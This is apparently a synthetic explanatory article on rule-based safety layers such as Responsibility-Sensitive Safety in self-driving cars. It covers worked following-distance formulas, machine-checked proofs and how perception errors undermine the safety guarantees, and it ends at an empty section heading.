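# Rule-based safety layers in autonomous driving that depend on learned perception

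## How a rule layer fits into a self-driving car

A rule layer is a set of explicit, human-written conditions that choose, limit or replace a self-driving car's commands. The standard example is a minimum following distance, which requires the car to brake when the gap to the car ahead becomes too small. Engineers add rule layers because neural networks now do much of the driving, and no one can prove how a large network will behave on an unfamiliar road. A following-distance rule is simple enough that engineers can write it as an inequality in a few speeds and braking rates, then prove that a car that obeys it will not hit the one in front.

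The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) acknowledge that no rule can keep a car out of every accident, because a car boxed in on a highway can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident. Their proofs concern real positions and speeds, but a car has only estimates of these, which come largely from neural networks for which there is no comparable proof.

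### From brake lights to brake pedal

Rule layers developed around the modular stack, a chain of programs in which each passes its result to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this stack as the dominant design for more than two decades. Suppose a self-driving car is 40 metres behind another car in the same lane, both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the driver in front brakes hard.

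Its sensors respond first. Cameras pick up the brake lights, lidar uses laser pulses to measure the shape and distance of the car ahead, and radar tracks its speed. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the robotaxi company Waymo, adds that radar keeps working when heavy rain, fog or dust blinds a camera. Satellite positioning, wheel sensors and a stored map locate the self-driving car on the road.

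The next stage is learned perception, in which neural networks turn the sensor data into a description of the road and the objects on it, called the scene state. For Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, it contains lanes, road edges, speed limits, right of way, anything that blocks the view, traffic lights, cones, police activity, stray obstacles, and vehicles and pedestrians with their size, speed and acceleration. In the example, the most important entry is a vehicle in the same lane, 40 metres ahead and slowing. The true state is what is actually on the road, which nobody knows exactly outside a simulator or a labelled recording.

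Prediction then forecasts where the other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning computes a path and a speed for the car, here a smooth deceleration, and control converts the plan into brake pressure. In Mobileye's implementation, this cycle repeats every 100 milliseconds, during which the following car travels two metres.

Every stage after perception uses only the scene state. If the scene state still lists the car ahead at its old speed of 20 metres per second half a second after its brake lights come on, the self-driving car will not slow down, even if prediction, planning and control all work correctly.

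### Three places for a rule

A rule can serve as the planner itself. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a classic car-following formula, sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) introduced PDM, a planner that builds on IDM. PDM performed strongly in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions change what it encounters next, in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. But hand-written rules are not necessarily safe, and PDM does not change lanes because attempts to do so often ended in collisions. Rule-based planners are also laborious to extend, since engineers have to write and tune new terms for each kind of situation.

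That labour is the usual reason for putting a rule around a learned planner instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several methods. Some systems mask unsafe actions so the planner cannot select them, and others replace an unsafe action with one from a precomputed safe set. Another switches to a rule-based planner whenever the learned planner's uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

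In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested a learned planner with a rule-based fallback layer on the streets of San Francisco. The planner is a network trained on 300 hours of human driving. The layer checks that the car can physically follow each trajectory the network produces, that the trajectory breaks no traffic law, and that it stays clear of the predicted positions of other road users. When a trajectory fails, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane, including an emergency stop, and picks the one closest to the network's plan that passes the checks. In simulation, the layer cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, but episodes of overly slow driving rose from 213.9 to 277.0.

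The 95% drop is impressive, but it measures only planning. The simulated scenes came from recorded perception output, so the scene state was correct by construction. The experiment therefore could not test what the fallback layer does when perception misses a car.

*Mosaic* (2026) combines the two arrangements. It runs a learned planner and a version of PDM side by side and verifies the trajectories of both. If both fail, the car makes an emergency stop, which needs no verification.

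The remaining place for a rule layer is at the end of the chain, between the planner and the brakes. Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview*, the documentation of an open-source RSS library, calls this arrangement "Doer-Checker". The planner proposes a command. The library checks whether the situation is dangerous under the RSS rules and, if it is, computes limits on acceleration, and a final stage clips the command to fit them. The library covers three of the five RSS rules, but not yet those on limited visibility and on evading a crash that someone else has started. Developers can choose where to put the library. According to Intel's *FAQ*, the Apollo driving software uses it inside the planner, while the CARLA simulator uses it as a checker and, optionally, to restrict the controls.

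With a late check, the rest of the car can be as complicated as its makers like. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains this with the simplex architecture, an older idea from control engineering. A complex controller drives for comfort and progress, a simple one only makes the car safe, and a switch chooses between them. The switch applies the RSS distance condition, and the simple controller carries out the proper response, the manoeuvre (usually braking) that RSS requires once a situation becomes dangerous. A safety proof then needs to cover only the switch and the simple controller, so the complex controller can be a black box.

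Some final checks use a learned model instead of explicit rules. Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that tests every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. It may well catch more problems than a handful of inequalities would, but a proof about an inequality does not apply to a learned checker.

Wherever the rule is placed, it uses a scene state, usually the same one the planner uses. In *SafetyNet*, the network and the fallback layer both depend on the car's perception system. Intel's design gives RSS its own data port, but the data come from the same sensing subsystem that feeds the planner. Moving a rule later in the chain protects the car from more kinds of bad plan but gives no extra protection from errors in the scene state.

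An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with one network, or several trained jointly, that maps sensor data to a planned path or directly to the controls. Some of these models skip explicit perception, while others learn object detection as a side task, as *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes. The difference matters for rules because checking a distance rule requires an explicit distance. The jointly trained model in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) also outputs objects and road elements, partly so that the car can validate its plans against them.

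### Four ways for perception to be wrong

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sort perception errors into four kinds. Perception can miss an object, so that the scene state shows an empty lane where a mattress has fallen off a truck. It can produce a ghost, an object that is not there, as when lidar pulses reflect off particles in the air and are recorded as an obstacle. It can detect a real object but measure it wrongly. Or it can place an object correctly but get its meaning wrong, such as when a red light enters the scene state as green.

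Wrong measurements are the easiest of these to underrate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the case of a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres away. The car must start braking at once, at 3 metres per second squared or more, if the vehicle is in its lane, but can carry on if the vehicle is at the roadside. The two positions might be five metres apart, which is an error of under 3.5% at that distance. An error of that size would seem acceptable in a sensor specification.

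Many perception errors are harmless, such as misreading the signal for a turn the car is not making, so the RSS paper singles out two kinds that affect safety. A safety-critical miss is a dangerous situation that perception classifies as safe, which means no safety rule is triggered. A safety-critical ghost is a safe situation that perception classifies as dangerous. It makes the car brake hard unnecessarily, which can cause a crash if the car is moving fast and another is close behind.

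Missed objects are the usual cause of safety-critical misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think measurement errors will seldom cause one, because a car that drives for comfort keeps well away from the limit. The two cars from the start of this section cast some doubt on that. Both travel at 20 metres per second, 40 metres apart. That is a gap of two seconds, so the rear car is not tailgating. With the sample parameters that Hasuo quotes (a response time of 0.3 seconds, comfortable braking at 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and emergency braking at 8 for the front one), the RSS formula requires about 34 metres. After 0.6 seconds of maximum braking, the front car has slowed to about 15 metres per second and the gap has shrunk to about 39 metres. If perception's estimate of the front car's speed lags by 0.6 seconds, the required gap is still calculated as 34 metres and the rule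 does not trigger. With the true speed, the required gap would be 45 metres. This is a safety-critical miss even though perception has detected the car in the right lane and at the right distance.

### What the proof covers

Engineers split the safety of a self-driving car into two parts. Functional safety concerns hardware and software failures, such as a broken circuit or a bug, and the car industry has a standard for it, ISO 26262. Nominal safety concerns whether the car chooses safe actions when all its hardware and software work as designed. A car with excellent functional safety can still crash because its decision logic is bad. RSS addresses nominal safety.

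A missed pedestrian is hard to classify as either a malfunction or a bad decision. No component has broken and the code contains no bug, since the network computed exactly what its weights determine. The decision was also sound for an empty road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list sensing mistakes separately from hardware and software failures among the things that could still make a provably safe policy cause an accident.

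The proofs have a matching gap, since they do not cover perception. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) splits the RSS safety claim into a lemma and an assumption. The lemma, which the paper proves, states that no collision occurs if all vehicles comply with the rules. The assumption is that all vehicles do comply. The paper places the vehicles' internal workings under the assumption, which keeps the mathematics manageable. Perception falls under it too, because a car that misjudges its distance from another vehicle can break a distance rule while its software registers full compliance.

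For a single car, the proof gives a conditional guarantee that the car causes no collision if the scene state is correct and other road users behave within stated limits, such as a maximum rate at which the car ahead can brake. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the car and the road surface, since the proper response only works if the brakes deliver the deceleration in the formula.

To state the first "if" more exactly, write *s* for the true state, *ŝ* for the scene state and *C* for the safety condition, such as the minimum gap. The theorem requires *C*(*s*) to hold when the proper response begins, but the car can only compute *C*(*ŝ*). So the proof applies to the actual car only if *C*(*s*) holds whenever *C*(*ŝ*) does. Safety-critical misses are exactly the cases where *C*(*ŝ*) holds and *C*(*s*) does not. The scene state doesn't have to be perfect, because an error that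 makes the gap look smaller than it is does not violate this requirement. Timing also matters. If perception finds a stopped car one second late, and the true gap is already too short by then, the car will brake as the rule requires, but it is no longer guaranteed to stop in time.

Mobileye's safety methodology sets a target of zero failures for the driving policy, based on the RSS proofs, but judges perception by its mean time between failures, which has to be measured. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) had already pointed out that RSS needs correct measurements for its equations when used as a safety checker, and in 2022 Hasuo still listed perceptual uncertainty as a direction for future work.

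To drop the first "if", an engineer would have to establish all of the following:

1. What the rule needs from perception. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, ask for a list of the facts to perceive, a detection range for each scenario, and bounds on uncertainty and delay. People write this specification, and they can leave things out.
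2. That the rule keeps the car safe for every true state those bounds allow, given what perception reports. This is a matter for proof.
3. That the real perception system stays within the bounds. Here the evidence is measurement on labelled data, and it is only as good as the labels and the range of situations in the data.
4. That the roads the car will drive resemble the ones in the data, and that its sensors stay aligned and calibrated as they were in training. Software can flag unfamiliar inputs while the car drives, but much of this remains an assumption.
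5. That errors do not build up from one cycle to the next as the car acts on them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to test perception on recordings of human drivers, on the grounds that a reasonable driving policy changes little about what the sensors meet.
6. That the remaining failures are rare enough. The RSS paper's target is one accident of the car's own making per billion hours of driving, with sensing mistakes, hardware failures and software failures all counted in.

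## Writing a rule that can be proved safe

Hasuo defines an RSS rule as a pair: a safety condition and a proper response. The condition tests present quantities, such as positions and speeds, so a computer can evaluate it immediately. The response is a manoeuvre that usually ends with the car at a standstill. Someone must prove that if the condition holds when the car begins the response, the car will not collide while carrying it out. With that proof, the car can determine whether the response will avoid a collision over the next ten seconds by checking only present quantities.

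No pair has that property if other drivers can do whatever they like, so Hasuo lets the proof assume that they drive responsibly. The proof can also leave out freak events, such as a comet instantly stopping the car ahead. A second proof must show that the car's own response is responsible, so that others can assume the same of it. Hasuo admits that this second proof is only an informal argument, because a principle like "don't cut in recklessly" has no exact meaning until someone defines it for a particular situation. The collision proof is much more rigorous because it deals only with positions, speeds and accelerations.

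### The following-distance formula

In the simplest case, two cars drive the same way along a single lane and neither reverses. The safety condition is that the gap between them exceeds a distance *d*:

*d* = max{ 0, *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*) }

The table defines the symbols, gives the values for a worked example and marks what perception has to supply.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example | Must perception supply it? |
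|---|---|---|---|
| gap | Free distance from the rear car's front bumper to the front car's rear bumper | must exceed *d* | Yes |
| *w* | Speed of the front car | 25 m/s | Yes |
| *v* | Speed of the rear car, which is the self-driving one | 25 m/s | No, the car measures its own speed |
| *ρ* | Response time, the longest delay before the rear car brakes | 0.3 s | In part, because the delay includes perception's computing time |
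| *a* | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² | No, engineers can limit it |
| *b* | Braking that the rear car guarantees after the response time | 4 m/s² | Only if the value varies with the road surface |
| *B* | Hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car | 8 m/s² | Only if the value varies with the type of vehicle or the surface |

The condition also depends on facts that do not appear as symbols. Perception has to establish that a car is ahead, in the same lane and facing the same way.

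Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive the formula from the worst case the assumptions allow. The front car brakes at *B* until it stops. The rear car accelerates at *a* for the whole response time, then brakes at *b*. Because *b* is smaller than *B*, once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, so comparing the two stopping points is enough.

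In the example, both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). During the response time, the rear car covers 7.6 metres and speeds up to 25.6 metres per second. It then needs another 81.9 metres to stop, for a total of 89.5 metres. The front car stops in 39.1 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of about 50.5 metres, or two seconds, which matches the rule of thumb many drivers learn. If the front car is stationary, there is no stopping distance to subtract, so the rear car needs the full 89.5 metres.

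When the gap falls to *d*, the situation becomes dangerous in the RSS sense and the proper response begins. For up to *ρ* seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped. The front car's only duties are not to brake harder than *B* and not to roll backwards.

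### From one stop to a whole journey

The formula covers a single braking manoeuvre. To cover an entire drive, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction. They show that the car starts out safe, and that each safe moment leads to another with no collision in between.

The induction starts when the rear car first moves off. The proper response forbids it to start in a dangerous situation, so the gap is safe at that moment. If the gap stays safe from then on, there is no collision, since two cars cannot touch without first coming too close. Otherwise, when the gap first becomes too short, it is still as long as *d*, and the rear car begins the manoeuvre from which the formula was derived. This prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, in which case it waits until the gap is safe. Either way, the gap becomes safe again and the argument repeats from that moment.

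The induction works because the car starts to respond while the gap is still long enough to avoid a collision, so the guarantee no longer holds if detection is late.

### The rest of the road

Following distance is the first of five "common sense" rules in RSS, and the others extend the same method to more complicated traffic.

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. RSS defines a safe sideways distance much as it defines the lengthwise one: both cars drift towards each other for the response time, then brake sideways, and a small margin must remain. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, and the car responds in the direction that became unsafe last. A car alongside another must therefore stop drifting towards it, but need not brake.
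3. Right of way is given, not taken. A green light gives a car priority over cross traffic. If another car is stuck in the junction, though, the car with the green light must still brake for it when there is room to stop.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must. When another driver fails to respond properly, the car has to look for an evasive manoeuvre, but only among those that keep its proper response to everyone else.

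These rules define who is responsible for a crash, so following them does not always prevent one. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red signal at a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If the car does not have room to stop and hits the pedestrian, it is not responsible under RSS.

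RSS compares the car with each other road user separately, because a proof about all the dozens of vehicles on a busy road at once would be infeasible. Each comparison yields an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies all the others. This works because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately did not require a car to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. With such a rule, a car with a tailgater behind and a braking car in front would have to accelerate and brake at once, and engineers would have to consider all the vehicles together. Roads that cross or merge can create similar conflicts, which RSS resolves by defining each response relative to the car's own route. If another car's route is unclear, the check covers every route it might take.

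The rule also needs assumptions about road users the car cannot see. If a car assumed that every hidden spot might contain a vehicle travelling at any speed, it could never pull out past a building onto a main road. RSS therefore lets the car ignore hidden dangers that it classes as unreasonable, such as vehicles moving faster than a limit that depends on the place and on who has priority. The car approaches the junction slowly enough to cope with anything below that limit. Likewise, RSS lets it assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not dart out.

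The other class consists of situations that could arise only if someone else had already broken the rules. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second may be following another that hides a stationary vehicle from view. Even if it brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the follower needs 45 metres to stop for the hidden vehicle, and drivers on a busy motorway often leave less than that. RSS allows the follower to assume that the car in front is keeping its own safe distance. If that car swerves aside at the last moment, the follower may hit the stationary vehicle, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that responsibility for such a crash is unclear. But they prove that no collision occurs if everyone obeys the rules, even when some road users are hidden.

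The visibility rule also requires the scene state to show which parts of the road the sensors cannot see, in addition to the objects that perception detects.

### What the machine-checked proofs found

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. Other researchers have since redone parts of them in proof assistants, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and definitions.

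Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, used the proof assistant Isabelle and found faulty steps in the original proof. As they reconstruct it, the argument is that the two cars did not collide during an interval as long as the response time if the front car is ahead at both ends of the interval and the rear car is braking. This does not follow, and they give a counterexample in which the position curves cross inside the interval even though the front car is ahead at both ends.

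The theorem is still true. Their repaired proof, about 700 lines long, relies on the gap always staying longer than the difference between the two cars' braking distances, *v*²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*), or than zero if that difference is negative. In the worked example, the difference is 39.1 metres, and the remaining 11.4 of the 50.5 metres allow for the response time.

Extending the proof to any number of cars in a lane took only about 100 more lines. Proving the rule for sideways motion was far harder. The RSS paper describes the proof of its sideways distance formula as straightforward and omits it, but Crisafulli and colleagues had to distinguish 64 cases. They needed so many mostly because a car can move left as well as right, while the one-lane proof covers only forward speeds.

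Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. They verified the safe distances for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other, and left the sideways case for later. They also proved that both distances are minimal, meaning that if the cars start even slightly closer, some permitted sequence of accelerating and braking ends in a collision. So an engineer who finds 50.5 metres too long has to change one of the assumptions behind the formula.

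The formula assumes that the rear car might be accelerating as hard as it can when the danger arises, but a car can measure its own acceleration. Crisafulli and colleagues substitute the actual value and prove that the resulting shorter distance is still safe. In the example, a car holding a steady speed would need 46.6 metres. The change also makes the ride smoother, because the car can ease off gradually instead of alternating between free driving and braking.

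Proofs like these concern a mathematical model, so Strauss and Mitsch also needed to compare the model with running software. From the verified model they generated a monitor, a small program that checks whether each observed move is one the model permits. They then simulated a following car with a faulty controller. The monitor raised an alarm when the controller accelerated for one time step too long. At that point, the proper response would still have prevented the crash.

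Haydon and colleagues extended formal proof to intersections. They tested one of the resulting conditions in experiments and found it safe without being overly conservative. None of this work covers perception. Crisafulli and colleagues list "Sensors are perfect" as their first assumption, and they also assume that no actor is mistaken for another, such as a car for a pedestrian.

### Choosing the numbers

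A proof holds for any parameter values, but the values determine whether the car is pleasant to ride in and whether the proof's assumptions are true. The next table changes one value at a time in the worked example. The last column is calculated for a lane of identical cars, each 4.5 metres long, travelling at 25 metres per second and keeping exactly the required gap.

| Change to the example | Required gap | Cars per hour in the lane |
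|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 m | 1,640 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 58.3 m | 1,430 |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 89.5 m | 960 |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.3 s | 78.1 m | 1,090 |
| Own car guarantees 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 23.1 m | 3,260 |

Assuming that the front car can brake harder is safer, because fewer real drivers will exceed the assumed limit, but it requires a larger gap between the cars. If the rule assumes no limit, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that extreme because it would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

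The drawback of the last row is that the car must brake at 6 metres per second squared whenever the rule triggers. Passengers and the driver behind will notice braking that hard, and on a wet road the tyres may not have enough grip for it. Hasuo takes the example's values, including the comfortable braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, from Xu, Wang and Wu, who calibrated RSS on recordings of everyday human driving.

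The response time depends partly on the design of the computer system. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies a car that sends its trajectory planning to a nearby server over a wireless link, which lengthens the response time and therefore the safe distance. The car uses the server freely while the gap is long enough for the slower response. When the gap is too short for that, the car can keep using the server but prepares to switch back to its own computer. It switches, and begins the proper response, once the gap is also too short for its local response time plus the time the switch takes.

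Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the values, since these amount to rules about what drivers may expect of one another. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* proposes that industry and standards bodies work them out together, probably with regulators as facilitators.

The main standard in this area is IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), it sets out a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model, and gives methods for checking that a model takes them into account. The 2022 edition is still active, with an amendment, 2846a, that IEEE says covers more lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. The amendment was published in May 2026 (IEEE, 2026). IEEE 3321, a companion guide to applying the assumptions, was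 published in April 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The IEEE working group has also reviewed research on how road users actually move. Developers can agree on which assumptions to consider and still disagree about the right braking rate for a particular road.

### Brakes, tyres and ice

The formula treats the two braking rates as known numbers. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, by Koopman, Osyk and Weast, shows how hard they are to know. A car's braking depends on its tyres, the temperature and wear of its brakes, and the road surface. Downhill, gravity works against the brakes. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for turning, leaving less for stopping. The front car may have better tyres than the ones its maker fitted. Even on the same stretch of snowy road, the front car might brake on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

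Koopman and co-authors calculated how braking assumptions change the safe following distance at 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (about 5.9 metres per second squared) and the front car can brake at 1 g at most, the distance is 40.5 metres. If the rear car might be on ice, where it can count on only 0.05 g, the distance is 695 metres. A car that always allowed for the worst case would be unusable on dry roads in summer.

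Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested different parameter values for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and co-authors develop this into a system that divides the conditions in which the car may operate into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and sets bounds on braking within each. Engineers can then prove the rule safe for each region, and the car switches between their bounds as it drives. It might switch to a more cautious region before it crosses a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has not detected any ice.

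The same scheme handles the child behind the parked car. A street is low risk in the middle of the night and higher risk when children are nearby. When a ball rolls into the road, the car switches to a region where it drives very slowly. This is more cautious than the RSS assumption that nobody hidden will dart out, and closer to how a careful person drives.

The scheme still leaves some uncertainty, as its inventors acknowledge. The uncertainty is now in whether the car has chosen the right region rather than in the formula, and the car again depends on perception to recognise ice or a rolling ball. The scheme also doesn't cover some cases. If the road turns from dry to icy halfway through an emergency stop, a distance that was safe when braking began may no longer be enough.

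Koopman and co-authors also found a gap in the formula itself. It compares only the points where the two cars stop, which is valid if the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 20 and can brake at only 4. With the other values from the worked example, the formula requires a gap of 17.6 metres. But the cars come closest about three seconds into the manoeuvre, while both are still moving, and avoiding contact then requires a starting gap of 20.7 metres. A rear car that started 19 metres behind would satisfy the formula and still crash. The original theorem still holds, because it assumes that the front car brakes harder, but an engineer who plugs in measured braking rates could easily violate that assumption. Koopman and co-authors give an extended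 formula for these cases.

Intel funded this research, and one of its authors worked there, so the criticism came from people who wanted to use RSS. By 2021 there was enough work of this kind for a survey. *Towards a Formal Model for Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (Elli and Weast, 2021) covers proposed enhancements, studies of parameter values, and ways of handling uncertain perception.

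Another objection is that RSS can make one car solely responsible for a crash when most people would blame both drivers. If a car without priority has edged into a junction and can no longer stop clear of it, RSS may require only the car with priority to brake, which makes only that car responsible if they crash. Mobileye accepts that this looks odd but argues that it errs in the right direction, because RSS governs the self-driving car and Mobileye intends it never to clear that car of blame where a person would find it at fault.

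Hasuo raises a more practical problem, coverage. Each rule applies to one kind of situation and needs its own proof, and the number of situations is huge. Hasuo proposes putting the available rules in a safety layer anyway. The car then has a guarantee in the situations they cover, and in the others it relies on its main controller without a guarantee. Proved rules stay proved, so the collection can grow for decades. Some additions make the rules less restrictive. One allows swerving as well as braking as a proper response, so the car can safely follow at a shorter distance.

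### Other ways to write the rule

RSS is one of several formal safety models, and the alternatives differ mainly in what they compute. An IEEE white paper (2023) examines how several of these models use assumptions about other road users.

Fail-safe motion planning, developed by Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff at the Technical University of Munich, replaces the fixed formula with calculations made as the car drives. The software works out every position that other road users could reach over the next few seconds while obeying traffic law. It accepts a new plan only if it can find an emergency trajectory that branches off from the plan and brings the car to a safe state without entering any of those positions. If it finds none, the car follows the emergency trajectory it already has. This method adapts to the exact shape of the road but takes much more computing than checking an inequality.

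Nvidia's Safety Force Field is closer to RSS. Every road user has a safety procedure, such as braking firmly in its lane, and claims the space it would pass through during that procedure. When two claimed spaces are about to overlap, both road users must do at least as much to avoid a collision as their safety procedures would. Safety Force Field combines braking and steering in a single calculation, whereas RSS treats lengthwise and sideways motion separately.

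In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed rulebooks to handle conflicts between rules. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory breaks it, and engineers rank the rules by importance. The car prefers trajectories that respect the higher-ranked rules, even if they break lower ones, so it can cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. The ranking gives a defensible choice when no option satisfies every rule, but it does not prove that the car will avoid a collision.

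Like RSS, all of these methods start from the positions and speeds of other road users. Rulebooks may depend even more on perception, because ranking a cyclist's safety above obeying a lane marking helps only if the perception system identifies both the cyclist and the marking correctly.

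## Turning perception errors into safety margins

The simplest defence against an imperfect scene state is a larger gap, and the extra distance needed depends on which entry is wrong. The table shows how each perception error, taken alone, changes the result of the safe-distance formula. It uses the earlier example of two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, where the rear car needs a gap of 50.5 metres.

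| Perception error | What the rule works with | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Front car's speed read as 27 m/s instead of 25 | Required gap of 44.0 m | Required gap of 50.5 m |
| Range read 10% too long | A gap of 50.6 m, which passes | A gap of 46 m, which is 4.5 m too short |
| Stationary car read as moving at 25 m/s | Required gap of 50.5 m | Required gap of 89.5 m |
| Car missed | No distance at all | Required gap of 50.5 m |
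| Stationary ghost in the lane | Required gap of 89.5 m | Empty lane |

An error in range passes through the formula unchanged, but an error in the front car's speed is amplified because the formula subtracts that car's braking distance, *w*²/(2*B*). At 25 metres per second, overestimating that speed by 1 metre per second shortens the required gap by about 3 metres.

Suppose the rear car follows at 44 metres because of the first error, and the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows. If the rear car brakes at the planned 4 metres per second squared, it hits the stationary front car at about 7 metres per second (26 km/h). Braking at 4.4 metres per second squared would prevent the crash. The formula assumes comfortable braking, so on a dry road the car can brake somewhat harder than planned, a reserve that no one counted as a margin for perception errors. The third error uses up nearly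 all of that reserve. A car that first responds 50.5 metres from a stationary vehicle has to brake at about 7.6 metres per second squared, which may be more than a wet road allows.

The first four errors can each produce a safety-critical miss, and the last produces a safety-critical ghost. If the car brakes hard for the ghost, a driver following one second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the car, even if they brake equally hard.

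Adding a safety margin helps the car catch dangerous situations it would otherwise miss, but it also creates more ghosts, which are safe situations the car treats as dangerous. If an engineer adds 10 metres to a required gap of 50.5 metres, every true gap between 50.5 and 60.5 metres becomes a ghost. These ghosts are mild if the planner normally keeps the larger distance anyway, but they cause unnecessary braking whenever another vehicle merges into the gap.

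### Measuring in lanes instead of metres

The rule also depends on which lane a vehicle is in, so a small error in the vehicle's estimated position can switch the rule on or off. In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, an error of five metres was enough to do this.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an accuracy of 10 centimetres at 150 metres unrealistic for reasonably priced sensors, but an accuracy of 10%, or 15 metres, feasible. They propose measuring position along and across the lane separately, with a relative error for distance along the lane and an absolute error for the sideways offset from the lane's centre, measured in lane widths. The larger of the two errors counts. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a sideways error of five metres is 1.4 lane widths, which far exceeds an allowed error of 0.1. Cameras suit this measure because the lane markings and the vehicle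 appear in the same image.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that small errors in lane units lead to driving decisions that are nearly as good as the best available. Their result concerns comfort, and it assumes that the value of a manoeuvre changes gradually as the measurements change. But a following-distance rule changes abruptly at the lane line, applying in full to a vehicle just inside it and not at all to one just outside. Lane units keep the error visible in a specification, but the driving system still needs a policy for when it is unsure which side of the line a car is on, such as braking enough to be safe in either case.

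### Covering every state that perception allows

An engineer who knows the largest possible errors can calculate the margin. Suppose perception overestimates the range by at most 10% and the front car's speed by at most 2 metres per second. When it reports 25 metres per second, the front car may be travelling at only 23, which requires a gap of 56.4 metres. The reported gap must be 10% longer than that, or 62.1 metres. The lane of identical cars from the previous section would then carry about 1,350 cars an hour instead of 1,640. In return, the conditional guarantee would hold even if the scene state were not exactly correct, as long as the errors stayed within these two bounds.

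Rick Salay, Krzysztof Czarnecki and colleagues extended this idea to non-numerical entries in a method called PURSS (Perceptual Uncertainty Aware RSS). Czarnecki describes it in a 2019 slide deck, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*. Perception outputs a set of credible states instead of a single one. A speed becomes an interval, and an uncertain type becomes a broader category, such as "lane obstruction" for something that could be a moving vehicle or a fixed object. The rule then permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

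The method also identifies which perception errors matter for safety. RSS defines a set of safe actions for each state, so a misperception creates a risk only if RSS permits an action in the reported state that it forbids in the true state. If RSS permits the same actions in both states, the error does not affect safety, even if a benchmark counts it as large. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), perception's confidence that its set of possible states contains the true state is a lower bound on the probability that the permitted actions are safe. The probability can be higher because an action can still be safe when the true state is outside that set.

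Czarnecki derives example requirements for perception from this. Perception must determine whether anything obstructs the lane to a level of 10⁻⁹ at all times, with the distance correct to within 5 centimetres. It must distinguish a moving vehicle from a fixed object to a level of only 10⁻⁴, for 90% of the time, with the distance correct to within 25 centimetres and the speed to within half a metre per second. These are targets, not measurements of any detector, and the first looks hard to meet given what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say about 10 centimetres at long range.

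The second pair of tolerances would raise the required gap in the example only slightly, from 50.5 to 52.2 metres. Uncertainty about the type of object has a much larger effect. If perception can identify the object only as a "lane obstruction", the set includes a stationary object, and the rear car needs 89.5 metres. Most of the caution in such a system therefore comes from uncertainty about categories rather than imprecise measurements.

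### Accepting a stated risk

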